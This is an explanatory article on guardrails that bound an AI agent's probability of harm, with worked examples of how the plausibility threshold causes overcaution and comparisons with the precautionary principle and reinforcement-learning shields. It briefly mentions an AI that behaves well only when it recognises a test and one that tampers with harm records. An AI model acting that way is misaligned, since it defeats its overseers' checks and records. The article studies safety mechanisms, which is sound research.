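# Overcaution and the Plausibility Threshold in Conservative Harm Estimation

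## What is a cautious harm bound, and what does its plausibility threshold do?

Conservative harm estimation is an AI safety method for deciding which actions an AI system may take. A guardrail, which is a program that checks each proposed action at run time, estimates how likely the action is to cause harm and blocks it if the estimate is too high. The estimate is deliberately high. When several accounts of the world fit the evidence, the guardrail uses one that predicts a relatively high chance of harm. The resulting estimate, called a cautious harm bound, should therefore be at or above the true probability of harm, even though that probability is unknown. The drawback is overcaution, in which a bound far above the true probability leads the guardrail to block harmless actions. How far the bound exceeds the true probability depends largely on the plausibility threshold, a setting that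 determines how improbable an account of the world can be and still be considered.

In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argues for checking an AI's actions one by one. He describes tests before release as spot checks. A failed test shows developers that something is wrong, but passing every test doesn't rule out that conditions in use will differ from those in the test, or that the system recognised the test and behaved well only during it.

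*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) gives the mathematics and introduces the problem with a committee of "wise" humans. Each member holds a different theory about the world. All the theories fit the available data equally well, and one member is right, but nobody knows which. When someone proposes an action, each member gives a probability that it will lead to harm. The committee could average these probabilities, giving each member equal weight. This works as long as the majority agrees with the member who is right, but if that member is a lone pessimist, the average understates the risk. To guarantee that it doesn't underestimate the risk, the committee has to use the highest probability anyone gives, because the right member's probability cannot exceed it.

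Under this rule, a single committee member with an implausible theory could veto everything, so Bengio and colleagues correct for how plausible each member's theory is.

### Theories, weights and harm

A theory is one complete hypothesis about how the world produces observations and harm. For an agent that moves between states, a theory could be a full set of transition probabilities, which give the chance of reaching each next state after each action in each current state. The true theory is the one that generates the data, and it is not given to the guardrail.

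Before any data arrives, each theory has a prior weight, and these weights sum to one. Bayes' rule turns them into posterior weights by multiplying each one by the probability that the theory gave to the data so far, then rescaling the results to sum to one. Theories that predicted the data well gain weight relative to those that predicted it badly.

Harm is a yes-or-no event, written H = 1 when it happens. Bengio and colleagues leave open what counts as harm. It might be the agent entering one of a set of forbidden states, or breaking a rule written in ordinary language, in which case theories can also differ on what the rule means. The method only requires each theory to assign a probability of harm to a given action in a given context. The "true probability of harm" is the probability under the true theory, and it can be anything from 0 to 1.

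One way to combine the theories is the posterior average, which averages the probability of harm over all of them, weighted by their posterior probabilities. A correct warning of harm barely raises this average if the theory behind it has little weight. Another way is to take the maximum over every theory with any weight at all, but this is useless in a rich collection of theories, because for almost any action some theory will give a probability of harm close to one. The cautious harm bound is the maximum over only the theories that are plausible enough.

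### The plausible set

The definition of "plausible enough" goes as follows. Put the theories in order of posterior weight, w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ w₃ and so on, and fix a plausibility threshold α above 0 and at most 1. The theory in place n belongs to the plausible set if

wₙ ≥ α × (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ),

that is, if its weight is at least α times the summed weight of all theories ranked down to and including it. The cautious harm bound for an action is the highest probability of harm that any theory in the plausible set gives.

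The rule first appeared in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), which used it for a program that learns to imitate a human demonstrator. There, the candidates are models of the demonstrator, and the plausible set holds the models that "the imitator takes seriously". The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any model in the set gives it, and uses the remaining probability to hand the choice back to the demonstrator. The guardrail instead takes the highest probability of harm that any candidate in its plausible set gives.

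Suppose four theories have posterior weights 0.70, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.02. The table shows made-up probabilities of harm from a proposed action under each theory.

| | Posterior weight | Running total | Weight ÷ running total | Probability of harm | Weight × harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.007 |
| Theory 2 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.006 |
| Theory 3 | 0.08 | 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.004 |
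| Theory 4 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.018 |

With α = 0.1, the plausible set consists of Theories 1 and 2, and the bound is 0.03. Theory 3 narrowly misses the threshold because 0.08 is less than a tenth of 0.98. With α = 0.01, all four theories pass and the bound rises to 0.90. If Theory 1 is true, the true probability of harm is 0.01, so both bounds err on the side of caution, the first by a factor of three and the second by a factor of ninety.

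The posterior average for the same action is 0.035, slightly above the bound at α = 0.1, because the average includes a small contribution from Theory 4, which the higher threshold excludes. A maximum over a narrow set of theories can therefore be less cautious than an average over all of the theories.

Weights fall and running totals rise down the ranking, so once one theory fails the test, every theory below it fails too. At α = 1, only the top theory remains in the set. For any α above zero, the set is finite even when the collection of theories is infinite. For example, with a top weight of 0.70 and α = 0.01, at most 36 theories can pass. Lowering α can add theories but never removes any, so the bound either rises or stays the same.

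### The guarantee

Bengio and colleagues prove that if the threshold α is smaller than δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the cautious harm bound is never below the true probability of harm, across all time steps and contexts simultaneously. Here δ is the failure probability, the chance one is willing to accept that the guarantee does not hold. The data do not have to be independent draws from one unchanging source (the "i.i.d." condition). This matters for an agent because what it observes depends on what it does, and what it does changes as it learns.

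This is because the true theory's posterior weight is unlikely ever to fall far below its prior. Averaged over the data that the true theory generates, the reciprocal of its weight does not grow, and a standard inequality for such processes implies that the weight has at most a δ chance of ever dropping below δ times the prior. Bengio and colleagues compare the reciprocal to the price of a share on which nobody can expect to profit. If the share had a better than one-in-twenty chance of rising twentyfold, buying it and waiting would be a winning strategy. So if α is below δ times the prior, the true theory stays in the plausible set with probability at least 1 − δ. As long as it does, the maximum over the set is at least as high as the true theory's own value.

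Suppose the four theories above started with equal prior weights of 0.25. At α = 0.01, the condition requires δ to be above 0.04, so the guarantee holds with a probability of about 96%, but this setting also puts a one-in-a-hundred risk at 90%. At α = 0.1, the condition requires δ to be above 0.4, so the guarantee holds with a probability of about 60%, which few people would accept for anything dangerous.

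The condition on α becomes stricter with more theories. If the true theory starts with a prior weight of one in a million and δ is 1%, α must be below one in a hundred million. Cohen and colleagues advise setting α a few orders of magnitude below the true theory's prior weight. In a toy example with about half a million candidate models, they set it at 10⁻¹⁴.

Everything here assumes that the true theory has positive prior weight. If it has none, no α satisfies the condition, and the posterior may never settle. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin observed by someone whose prior is split evenly between a coin biased towards heads and one equally biased towards tails. As the tosses accumulate, the posterior weight on each wrong theory keeps returning arbitrarily close to both zero and one.

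### Two other ways to pick the pessimistic theory

Bengio and colleagues also study the product rule, which has no plausibility threshold. For a given action, the bound is the probability of harm under the theory with the largest product of posterior weight and probability of harm. Their result for this rule does require i.i.d. data, as well as distinct theories. Under those conditions, once there is enough data, the bound never falls below the true probability of harm. By then the true theory has the largest posterior weight, so any theory with a larger product must have a higher probability of harm. The result does not establish how much data is needed.

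The rule is not lenient, even though it has no threshold to set. In the table, Theory 4 has the largest product, 0.018 against 0.007 for Theory 1, so the bound is again 0.90. When the heavily weighted theories all put the risk of an action near zero, a theory with very little weight can set the bound just because its harm estimate is high. Theory 4 would continue to set the bound until its weight fell to roughly 0.008.

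Products can also give a much weaker guarantee without the i.i.d. condition. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm is at most the largest product divided by (δ × the prior weight of the true theory). For the four theories, with equal priors and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.018 ÷ 0.0125, or 1.44. Since no probability exceeds 1, it excludes nothing. Bengio and colleagues point out this defect and prefer the plausible set, though they note that the set is much harder to approximate than the posterior alone.

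*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) presents an older construction for an agent that pursues reward, with theories called "world-models". The agent takes world-models from the top of the ranking until their total posterior weight exceeds a share β, the pessimism level. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models. An agent with β = 0.95 is called "95% pessimistic". For the weights in the table, β = 0.95 keeps Theories 1, 2 and 3, whose weights sum to 0.98, and β = 0.99 adds Theory 4.

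Raising β makes an agent more cautious, while raising α makes a guardrail less cautious. The α rule includes a theory if its own posterior weight is large enough. The β rule uses a theory's weight only to rank it, and includes the theory if those ranked above it do not yet cover the required share of the total weight. Still, 1 − β works much like α, since any theory with a posterior weight above 1 − β is certain to be in Cohen and Hutter's set.

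Their safety theorem also has a familiar form. For any event that has never happened, within a broad class defined by how hard the event is to detect, the chance that the agent causes it for the first time on its own initiative is at most 1 − β divided by a prior weight. This is the prior weight of a modified copy of the true world-model, identical to it until the event occurs and with zero reward from then on. The copy is usually false, but the proof works because the agent cannot rule it out, and so avoids the event or leaves the decision to a human or another trusted policy. Some overcaution is thus part of how this agent stays safe, which matters when considering proposals to remove it.

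### Three dials

Besides α, a guardrail built on the plausible set has a rejection threshold C. It blocks an action when the estimated probability of harm is above C. With C = 0.05, the guardrail allows the action in the table at α = 0.1, where the bound is 0.03, but blocks it at α = 0.01, where the bound is 0.90.

Raising either α or C makes a guardrail more permissive, but in different ways. α is a share of posterior weight that determines which theories enter the calculation, while C is a probability of harm that determines how much estimated risk is acceptable. To allow the blocked action while keeping α = 0.01, C would have to rise to 0.90. The guardrail would then also allow an action with an 85% chance of harm under all four theories.

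The failure probability δ describes how far one can trust the bound, and the guardrail never uses it at run time. It is tied to α through the condition on the prior weight of the truth. It is not a probability of harm. Even when the guarantee holds, an admitted action can carry a true risk of up to C.

Notation varies between papers. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) uses α for the level at which its guardrail withholds an output, which is the role of C. Unlike C, this α is a threshold on the increase in the log-odds of harm compared with withholding the output.

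### What the guarantee leaves out

Overcaution is the amount by which the estimated probability of harm exceeds the true probability, together with the safe actions blocked as a result. An overestimate blocks a safe action only when the true probability is at or below C and the bound is above C, as with the example action at α = 0.01. At α = 0.1 and C = 0.05, the bound in the example is 0.02 too high, but the action still passes. If an action has a true risk of 0.30 and a bound of 0.90, the guardrail should block it even without the overestimate.

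The guarantee does not limit overestimates, because it requires only that, with high probability, the bound does not fall below the true probability of harm. A guardrail that returned 1 for every action would satisfy it without using any data or theories, and would block every action for any C below 1. Lowering α brings a guardrail closer to this behavior. In a small simulation by Bengio and colleagues, guardrails with α close to zero rejected almost all actions.

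"Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?" lists "Upper-bounding overcautiousness" first among its open problems. An earlier version of the list, in Bengio's post, calls it "Moderate overcautiousness". The aim is a bound that does not underestimate harm but does not "massively overestimate it" either. The difficulty is that some simple theories may fit even an arbitrarily large amount of data and still give harmless actions a high probability of harm. The open question is "Can we bound how much this harm-avoidance hampers the agent?" The paper cites Cohen and Hutter's work and suggests using a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour, but it proves no upper limit on the overestimate.

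## How can unlikely hypotheses block nearly every action?

A guardrail that takes the worst case over its plausible set of theories can block every available action, even if no single theory assigns a high probability of harm to more than one of them. This happens when, for each action, the set contains a different theory that assigns it a high probability of harm, even though the action is safe under the true theory.

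### Ten actions and ten alarms

Suppose an agent can choose between ten actions. The true theory has a posterior weight of 0.90 and gives each action a 0.1% chance of harm. Ten alarming theories, Alarm 1 to Alarm 10, have a weight of 0.01 each. Alarm 1 gives action 1 a 100% chance of harm and agrees with the true theory about the other nine. Alarm 2 does the same for action 2, and so on. The rejection threshold is C = 5%.

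For action 1, the posterior average is the sum of 0.90 × 0.001 from the true theory, 0.01 × 1 from Alarm 1, and 9 × 0.01 × 0.001 from the other alarms. This comes to about 1.1%. The other actions have the same average, so all ten pass.

The worst-case bound depends on whether the plausible set includes the alarms. The lowest-ranked alarm has a running total of 1.00, so it is included if its weight is at least α. When α is 0.01 or less, all ten alarms are in the set, the bound is 100% for every action, and the guardrail blocks them all. When α is 0.02, even the highest-ranked alarm would need a weight of 0.02 × 0.91, or about 0.018, to be included. Each alarm has a weight of 0.01, so only the true theory remains in the set, the bound drops to 0.1%, and all ten actions pass again.

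| Rule | Estimated probability of harm | Actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior average | 1.1% for every action | 10 |
| Plausible set, α = 0.02 | 0.1% for every action | 10 |
| Plausible set, α = 0.0105 | 100% for five actions, 0.1% for the other five | 5 |
| Plausible set, α = 0.01 | 100% for every action | 0 |
| Product rule | 100% for every action | 0 |

The guardrail switches from allowing everything to blocking everything between α = 0.01 and α ≈ 0.011, as the alarms enter one at a time. The alarms have equal weights, so their order depends on how the guardrail breaks ties, which Bengio and colleagues leave arbitrary. At α = 0.0105, the guardrail therefore blocks five actions and allows five equally safe ones. Adjusting the rejection threshold doesn't help, because any C from 0.1% to just under 100% leads to the same decisions.

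Lowering α adds little safety if the true theory is the one with most of the weight. In the example, lowering α from 0.02 to 0.01 blocks all ten actions. If the example's weights are also the prior weights, this change raises the probability that the guarantee holds from about 97.8% to about 98.9%.

The product rule blocks all ten actions whatever the value of α. For action 1, the product of weight and harm is 0.01 under Alarm 1 and 0.0009 under the true theory, so Alarm 1 sets the bound. It would do so until its weight fell below a thousandth of the true theory's weight, or below a millionth if the true risk were one in a million. The product rule is therefore slowest to clear the safest actions.

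Whether the posterior average is the sensible choice here depends on the stakes. The posterior assigns a 10% probability to one of the ten actions being certain to cause harm. An agent that tried them all in turn would have about an 11% chance of causing harm at least once. With C = 1%, the posterior average would block all ten actions too.

### Ten worst cases at once

Under each of the eleven theories, at least nine of the ten actions have only a 0.1% chance of harm. The guardrail still blocks all ten because it takes its estimate for each action from a different theory, and no single theory matches all ten estimates.

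A similar problem arises with robust Markov decision processes, which are used to plan a sequence of actions when the probabilities of moving between states are uncertain. The planner prepares for the worst probabilities within some allowed set. Grand-Clément and Si (2024), in *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describe a common assumption called sa-rectangularity, under which the probabilities for each state-action pair can vary independently of the others. The worst case for one action then doesn't limit the worst case for another.

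*Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) warns that assuming the worst case separately for each state can lead to highly conservative solutions. Researchers make assumptions of this kind anyway because they keep the calculations manageable. *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Ou and Bi, 2024) proves that without them the general problem is NP-hard, meaning no efficient method of solving it is known.

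Judging actions separately raises the bound on harm. If the guardrail instead judged a random choice among the ten actions as a single option, each alarm would give that option about a 10% chance of harm, because the agent has a one-in-ten chance of picking the action that the alarm predicts will be harmful. That is still above C, but with a hundred actions and a hundred such alarms, the chance would be about 1.1%, and the random choice would pass. Judged separately, all hundred actions would still have a bound of 100% if α were low enough to admit the alarms.

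The plausible set limits how many unlikely theories can block actions. With a top weight of 0.90 and α = 0.01, at most ten other theories can pass the test, so if each rules out one action, together they block at most ten. But the guarantee tends to require thresholds so small that this limit has no practical effect. At α = 10⁻¹⁴, the value from the imitation-learning example in the previous section, about ten trillion other theories could pass.

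### A copy of the truth with a disaster added

The alarms in the example are invented, but a rich class of theories contains many like them. In their safety proof, Cohen and Hutter show how to construct one for almost any event by modifying a copy of the true world-model.

An event E might be "the agent opens valve 3". Formally, E is a set of histories that each end in an action, and it happens when the agent's history, including its latest action, is in the set. The copy matches the true world-model until E happens and then gives zero reward forever, which is the worst outcome the agent can represent. The equivalent for a guardrail is a theory that matches the truth until E happens and then assigns probability 1 to harm.

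Cohen and Hutter define the agent's class of world-models to include every world-model that a program can run within certain limits on time and memory. To run the copy, a program only has to run the true world-model and check at each step whether E has happened. If the limits allow any running time that is polynomial in the number of steps, and a program can recognise E in polynomial time, then the copy also runs in polynomial time. It is therefore in the class and has a prior weight above zero, even if nobody ever thought of E.

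Data can't separate the copy from the truth before E happens. Up to that point, the two theories give every observation the same probability, so their weights rise and fall together:

weight of the copy ÷ weight of the truth = prior weight of the copy ÷ prior weight of the truth.

Suppose the true theory starts with a weight of 0.001 and the copy with 0.00001. After much data has eliminated their rivals, the true theory has a weight of 0.90 and the copy has 0.009. Evidence for the true theory has also made the copy's false alarm 900 times weightier. A threshold of α = 0.005 would have excluded the copy at the start, when rivals ranked above it held nearly all the weight, but admits it at the end. A guardrail can therefore become more cautious about an action as it receives more data.

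For ten actions that nobody has tried, this construction creates ten copies, one for each action. If the agent took action 1 and saw no disaster, the matching copy's weight would immediately drop to zero, but the guardrail blocks action 1 because of that copy. Other kinds of evidence can still reduce overcaution.

### The same copies prevent real disasters

These copies also make Cohen and Hutter's agent safe. If the pessimism level β is high enough for the agent to consult the copy for event E, any plan that immediately triggers E has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent avoids the plan or defers to its mentor. The designers don't have to list E as a danger, or even know how to describe it.

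If Alarm 7 in the ten-action example were true, the data so far would look the same, because nobody has tried action 7. Every theory would therefore have the same weight as before. With α = 0.02, the guardrail would allow action 7, and the disaster would follow. Lowering α to 0.01 would prevent the disaster but also block nine harmless actions.

Action 7 has the same numbers as the other nine, so no rule based only on these weights and harm probabilities can do better, except by luck in breaking ties. To block action 7 alone, the guardrail would need a prior that gave Alarm 7 more weight than the others, evidence it could get without trying the action, or some reason to limit its pessimism to certain questions.

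Bengio and colleagues describe a case in which such a theory would be valuable. In one theory, H = 1 means that harm has occurred. In another, H = 1 means that harm has been recorded. The theories make the same predictions as long as the recording system works, so the ratio of their weights stays constant and ordinary data cannot favour the correct one. An AI system that relied on the second theory could treat tampering with the records as a way to avoid harm. With a low enough α, both theories are likely to stay in the plausible set. If the first theory predicts that tampering is harmful, the guardrail can then block even the first attempt.

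### Does a simplicity prior weaken the alarms enough?

The copy is more complicated than the truth because it needs an extra clause about E, so a prior that favours simple theories should give it less weight. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes the standard version, in which a theory's prior weight is 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies the theory, so each extra bit halves the weight.

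If it takes 50 extra bits to describe E and attach the disaster to it, the copy has about 2⁻⁵⁰ times the weight of the truth, which is less than one part in a quadrillion and negligible in a posterior average. A plausible set with α = 0.01 would also exclude the copy, because once the truth has nearly all the weight, only copies that need about six extra bits or fewer can be included.

However, the guarantee requires α to be below δ times the prior weight of the true theory, which the simplicity prior also shrinks. If the true theory takes 1,000 bits to specify and δ is 1%, α must be below about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁷. The copy's weight is roughly 2⁻⁵⁰, far above this threshold. In general, once the truth has most of the weight, a threshold that meets this requirement excludes a copy only if its extra clause takes more bits than the true theory plus about seven, and few events in a complicated world take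 that many bits to describe.

Cohen and Hutter point out that the prior weight of the truth matters less if the agent first learns from a long series of actions that its mentor chooses. The posterior at the end of this period can serve as the new prior. If the true theory then has a weight of 0.90, an α just below 0.009 is low enough for δ = 1% and excludes the 50-bit copy.

This works only if the disaster isn't real. If it is real, the copy is the true theory, but data from a mentor who never triggers E can't raise its weight above 2⁻⁵⁰ times that of its harmless twin, so the new threshold would exclude it. A simplicity prior can reduce the weight of false disaster hypotheses enough to let the agent act, but it reduces the weight of true ones of the same length by the same amount.

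A simplicity prior may also favour the hypotheses that block the most actions. "The agent does something it has never done before" is a short description, and a single hypothesis that predicts harm whenever it applies blocks every new action. A hypothesis that predicts harm from one particular valve on one particular day takes more bits to describe and blocks much less.

There is also no unique way to count the bits, because a program's length depends on the reference machine, roughly the programming language it is written in. Switching machines changes every length by at most a constant, which is often harmless in theoretical results about prediction. Here, though, a constant of 50 bits could change a hypothesis's weight from one in a quadrillion to nearly that of the true hypothesis.

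Leike and Hutter show an extreme case of this problem for AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises its expected reward averaged over all computable environments. For any computable policy, they define an environment that behaves normally while AIXI follows the policy, then gives zero reward forever once AIXI deviates. Their "dogmatic prior" gives this environment most of the weight. As in Cohen and Hutter's construction, the weight stays constant while AIXI follows the policy. If the environment has 99% of the weight and rewards run from 0 to 1, AIXI expects less than 0.01 from deviating, so it keeps to the policy as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. AIXI already uses an average, so replacing the worst case with a posterior average gives no protection against a prior like this one.

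*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes the dogmatic prior in terms even closer to Cohen and Hutter's. Every environment has a copy that punishes deviation, and the prior gives the copy much more weight than the original. AIXI still has this problem, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) cites it as a reason the agent can fail to converge to optimal behaviour.

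The dogmatic prior is deliberately bad, and a designer could avoid it. But Leike and Hutter argue more broadly that an agent acting on any such prior explores too little to ever correct the prior's bias. They suggest that more exploration can reduce the problem. For a guardrail, exploring would mean allowing an action that a plausible theory predicts will be disastrous, to find out whether it is.

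## What if refusing to act is also dangerous?

A guardrail that blocks every action open to an agent makes sense only if doing nothing is safe. The rule described so far doesn't check this, because it estimates the harm from proposed actions but not from a refusal. This hardly matters for a program that recommends films, but if a program controls the cooling pumps of a chemical plant, refusing to open a valve may be more dangerous than opening it.

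Health and environmental regulators have faced the same problem for decades in the debate over the precautionary principle. The principle is roughly that they should act against a possible harm without waiting for proof of it.

### A rule that forbids every option

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein distinguishes weak versions of the principle from strong ones. Under the weak version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Sunstein does not object to this version. Strong versions call for strict regulation even when the evidence is speculative and the cost is high, and some put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. According to a declaration from the first European Seas at Risk conference, if the worst case is serious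 enough, even a small doubt about an activity's safety is enough to stop it. A guardrail with a very low α works in much the same way, because a theory with small posterior weight can be enough to block an action.

Sunstein objects to the strong principle because it gives no guidance, not because it is too strict. He argues that it forbids every option, including doing nothing. In one of his cases, the principle forbids building a nuclear plant because the plant carries some chance of a catastrophic accident. But it also forbids going without nuclear power, because a country that does so may burn more coal, which contributes to global warming. Sunstein grants that a country could turn to solar power or other renewables, but notes that these have their own problems of feasibility and cost.

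In another case, the US government was considering lowering the legal limit for arsenic in drinking water from 50 to 10 parts per billion. This would cost more than $200 million a year, and estimates of the lives it would save ranged from 5 to 112 a year. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency feared that the expense would force some water companies to close and leave their customers to dig private wells. Natural arsenic levels reach 700 parts per billion or more in parts of the country, so those customers could end up drinking more arsenic under the stricter limit.

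Sunstein argues that many people find the principle useful, even though it forbids everything, because they look at only some of the risks. They mind losing what they have more than missing out on an equal gain, and they overlook the side effects of regulation. When a regulator delays a new drug for further testing, people can easily imagine the patients the drug would have harmed, but not those who die waiting for it. A guardrail that estimates harm only for proposed actions similarly leaves out the harm caused by refusing to act.

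*Laws of Fear* (Sunstein, 2005) calls the strong precautionary principle incoherent because there are risks on all sides. Suppose a rule must judge every option, including doing nothing, forbid any option to which some plausible theory gives a probability of harm above a threshold C, and always permit at least one option. No rule can meet all three demands when, for each option, some plausible theory puts the risk above C. In that case, the strong precautionary principle forbids every option. A guardrail stays consistent by exempting refusal from judgment, but refusal may still be dangerous.

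Another way to avoid deadlock is to always choose the option with the lowest probability of disaster, but this rule lets a tiny difference in risk outweigh any benefit. Suppose one drug cures 95% of patients and another cures 5%, but the first drug's risk of killing the patient is one in a billion higher. The rule would select the second drug. Anyone who thinks a large enough benefit can justify a small enough increase in risk has to reject it, at least as a complete decision rule.

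### Ignoring far-fetched or tiny risks

Defenders of the principle can reply that it should cover only realistic dangers. Even the strong version that Sunstein criticises has a plausibility threshold, though not a numerical one. A risk needs some minimal scientific plausibility before it can justify regulation, and it isn't enough that "someone, somewhere" takes it seriously.

Such a threshold resolves the deadlock when the danger on one side is far-fetched. If the only case against a vaccine is a theory with almost no support, and the disease is real, excluding the theory leaves vaccination as the only acceptable option. The threshold doesn't settle the choice between nuclear power and coal, because the dangers of both are realistic. In a guardrail, raising α can exclude an improbable theory that an action will be disastrous, but it can't exclude the danger of refusing if the best-supported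 theory predicts that danger.

A defender could narrow the principle further and apply it only when the worst outcome is intolerable and caution sacrifices little. The principle would then give no guidance in the hard cases, where caution could itself lead to an intolerable outcome. And nobody can tell whether caution sacrifices little without first estimating its consequences.

De minimis rules instead ignore any risk below a numerical cut-off. The US Food and Drug Administration used one when it interpreted the Delaney Clause, a law against adding carcinogens to food. As Sunstein describes it, the ban applied to substances with a cancer risk greater than one in a million. This cut-off resembles the rejection threshold C more than α, because it applies to the probability of harm.

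Suppose one theory has a posterior weight of one in ten million and predicts certain harm, while another is well supported and puts the risk of harm at one in ten million. Each adds about the same amount to a posterior average, so a de minimis rule applied to the average ignores both. In a worst-case guardrail, the first theory raises the bound to 100% if α is low enough to admit it, while the second leaves the bound at one in ten million. A de minimis rule applied to the finished bound therefore cannot stop an improbable theory from blocking an action.

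A fixed probability cut-off also takes no account of the size of the harm. Sunstein gives the example of a 1-in-100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths, which he thinks deserves extremely serious attention. The expected loss is one life, the same as for an accident certain to kill one person, but a rule that ignored all probabilities below 1 in 10,000 would exclude only the first danger. Cut-offs also lead to paradoxes when many small risks add up. Even a well-chosen cut-off can permit an option only if its risk falls below the cut-off, and in the arsenic case neither option's risk clearly does.

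### Weighing the precaution as well

Other replies require regulators to examine the precaution as closely as the danger. Under guidelines the European Commission adopted in 2000, precautionary measures should be consistent with similar measures already taken and proportional to the chosen level of protection. Regulators should also examine the benefits and costs of "action or lack of action".

Consistency can mean applying the same standard of evidence to both sides. If a slight suspicion of harm is enough to ban nuclear power, an equally slight suspicion about its replacement is enough to rule out the ban. A consistent guardrail would use the same α for proposed actions and for refusals, so it could not treat a refusal as harmless just because nobody had checked whether it was. But if both options are harmful according to plausible theories, a consistent rule rejects both, so consistency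 reveals the deadlock without resolving it.

When acting and refusing to act are both dangerous, proportionality can break the deadlock by allowing the less dangerous option. Comparing the options requires an estimate for each and some way to weigh different kinds of loss. The Commission's guidelines give health precedence over economic considerations. Sunstein objects that a very slight gain in health wouldn't justify an enormous expense, and that large expenses themselves damage health.

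Plausibility conditions and de minimis rules determine which dangers count. Of the replies, only proportionality compares the serious dangers that remain on both sides and so offers a way to choose between them. Engineers can build the same kind of comparison into a safety mechanism.

### Shields with absolute and relative thresholds

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. A shield is a separate component that keeps the agent from taking unsafe actions. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) describes two kinds. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of permitted actions to choose from, and a post-shield replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one.

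A good shield prevents an agent from violating a specification while interfering as little as possible. Either goal is easy to achieve alone. A shield can prevent every violation by ignoring the agent and always following a known safe policy, or avoid interfering by accepting whatever the agent chooses. Cano Córdoba calls a shield "minimally correct" if it prevents every violation and, for every agent, interferes only where all other correct shields would. Such a shield never interferes with an agent that already obeys the specification.

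This ideal is achievable in some settings. Suppose the agent plays a game with known rules against its environment and must avoid certain states forever. The shield permits every action that leaves the agent able to stay safe, whatever the environment does. If the agent can stay safe from its starting position, the shield will always permit at least one action.

In other settings, no minimally correct shield exists. Cano Córdoba gives the example of an agent with two buttons, *a* and *b*, which must press *a* at least once. Since some agents would press *b* forever, a correct shield has to force a press of *a* at some point. But it would then interfere needlessly with an agent that was going to press *a* one step later. This overcaution arises even without uncertainty about how the world works. The definition also weights every interference equally, so needlessly blocking an emergency brake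 counts no more than needlessly blocking a lane change.

When outcomes depend on chance, there may be no action that guarantees safety. The designer can then choose a threshold for the probability of staying safe. An absolute shield allows an action if its probability of staying safe is at least the threshold. A relative shield allows an action if that probability is at least the threshold multiplied by the safest available action's probability of staying safe. The table uses a threshold of 0.6.

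| Safety of the best available action | Minimum safety, absolute shield | Minimum safety, relative shield |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.594 |
| 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 (no action passes) | 0.30 |

If the safest available action has a safety of 0.75, an action with a safety of 0.45 fails the absolute test but passes the relative one. If the safest action has a safety of 0.50, the absolute shield blocks every action. The relative shield always allows at least the safest action, because its threshold is a fraction of that action's safety. This is useful when a car is already skidding and has no safe manoeuvre left.

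The drawback of the relative shield is that its standard falls as the situation gets worse. In the middle row, it allows an action with a 55% chance of harm even though an action with a 25% chance is available. A higher threshold reduces this gap, and at 0.95 the shield would require a safety of about 0.71.

A relative shield also depends on estimates that differ between actions. If the worst-case bound is 100% for every action, as in the example of ten actions and ten alarms, every action has an estimated safety of zero. All ten tie for safest, so the relative shield admits them all. If refusal is also an option and has an estimated safety of 1, the shield blocks all ten again.

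### Comparing an output with no output

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio et al., 2026) describes a guardrail that makes this kind of comparison. The system is built around a Predictor, a model trained to estimate the probability that a statement is true. Designers first specify a harmful event H, which they can describe in ordinary language. Before the system releases an answer, the Predictor estimates how likely H is if the system releases it and if the system abstains. In both cases, it treats the system's output as an intervention that can change what happens next.

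The guardrail compares the two probabilities in log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p). If releasing the answer raises the log-odds of harm by at least a set margin, the system withholds the answer, which can trigger a safe fallback policy. With a margin of 1, the system withholds any answer that multiplies the odds of harm by about 2.7 or more. A margin of zero would be useless because the system would withhold even answers with no effect on the risk.

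Suppose releasing an answer carries a 2% risk of harm and abstaining carries a 1.5% risk. The log-odds are about −3.89 and −4.18, a difference of 0.29, so with a margin of 1 the system releases the answer. If abstaining carries only a 0.01% risk, its log-odds are about −9.21. The difference is 5.3, so the system withholds the answer. An absolute threshold of C = 1% would block the answer in both cases, and C = 5% would allow it in both.

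Using log-odds makes the guardrail especially strict when the background risk is low. With a margin of 1, it withholds an answer that raises the risk from one in a million to three in a million but allows one that raises it from 90% to 95%, even though the second answer adds 25,000 times as much risk.

Bengio and colleagues limit probabilities to a range from some small ε to 1 − ε. The stated purpose is only to keep the log-odds finite, but the limit also reduces this strictness because it is, in effect, a de minimis rule. If ε were one in a thousand, both of the tiny risks above would count as one in a thousand, and their difference would be zero.

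Comparing an answer with abstention also differs from comparing it with the safest alternative. If abstaining carries a 40% risk, the guardrail allows an answer with a 39% risk even when another answer carries only a 5% risk. A relative shield with a threshold of 0.9 would allow only the answer with the 5% risk, because it would require a safety of at least 0.855, which is 90% of that answer's 0.95.

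### An average in place of the worst case

This guardrail targets the posterior average over theories, not the worst case, so one alarming theory cannot determine the estimate by itself.

The Predictor only approximates the posterior, so Bengio and colleagues still allow for approximation error when they compare a probability with a threshold. If the estimate could be off by one percentage point, an estimate of 3.5% supports the conclusion that the posterior probability is below 5%, but an estimate of 4.5% doesn't. They also recommend abstaining when uncertainty is large and safety is critical. Neither measure helps if the posterior itself is wrong because the true theory has little weight.

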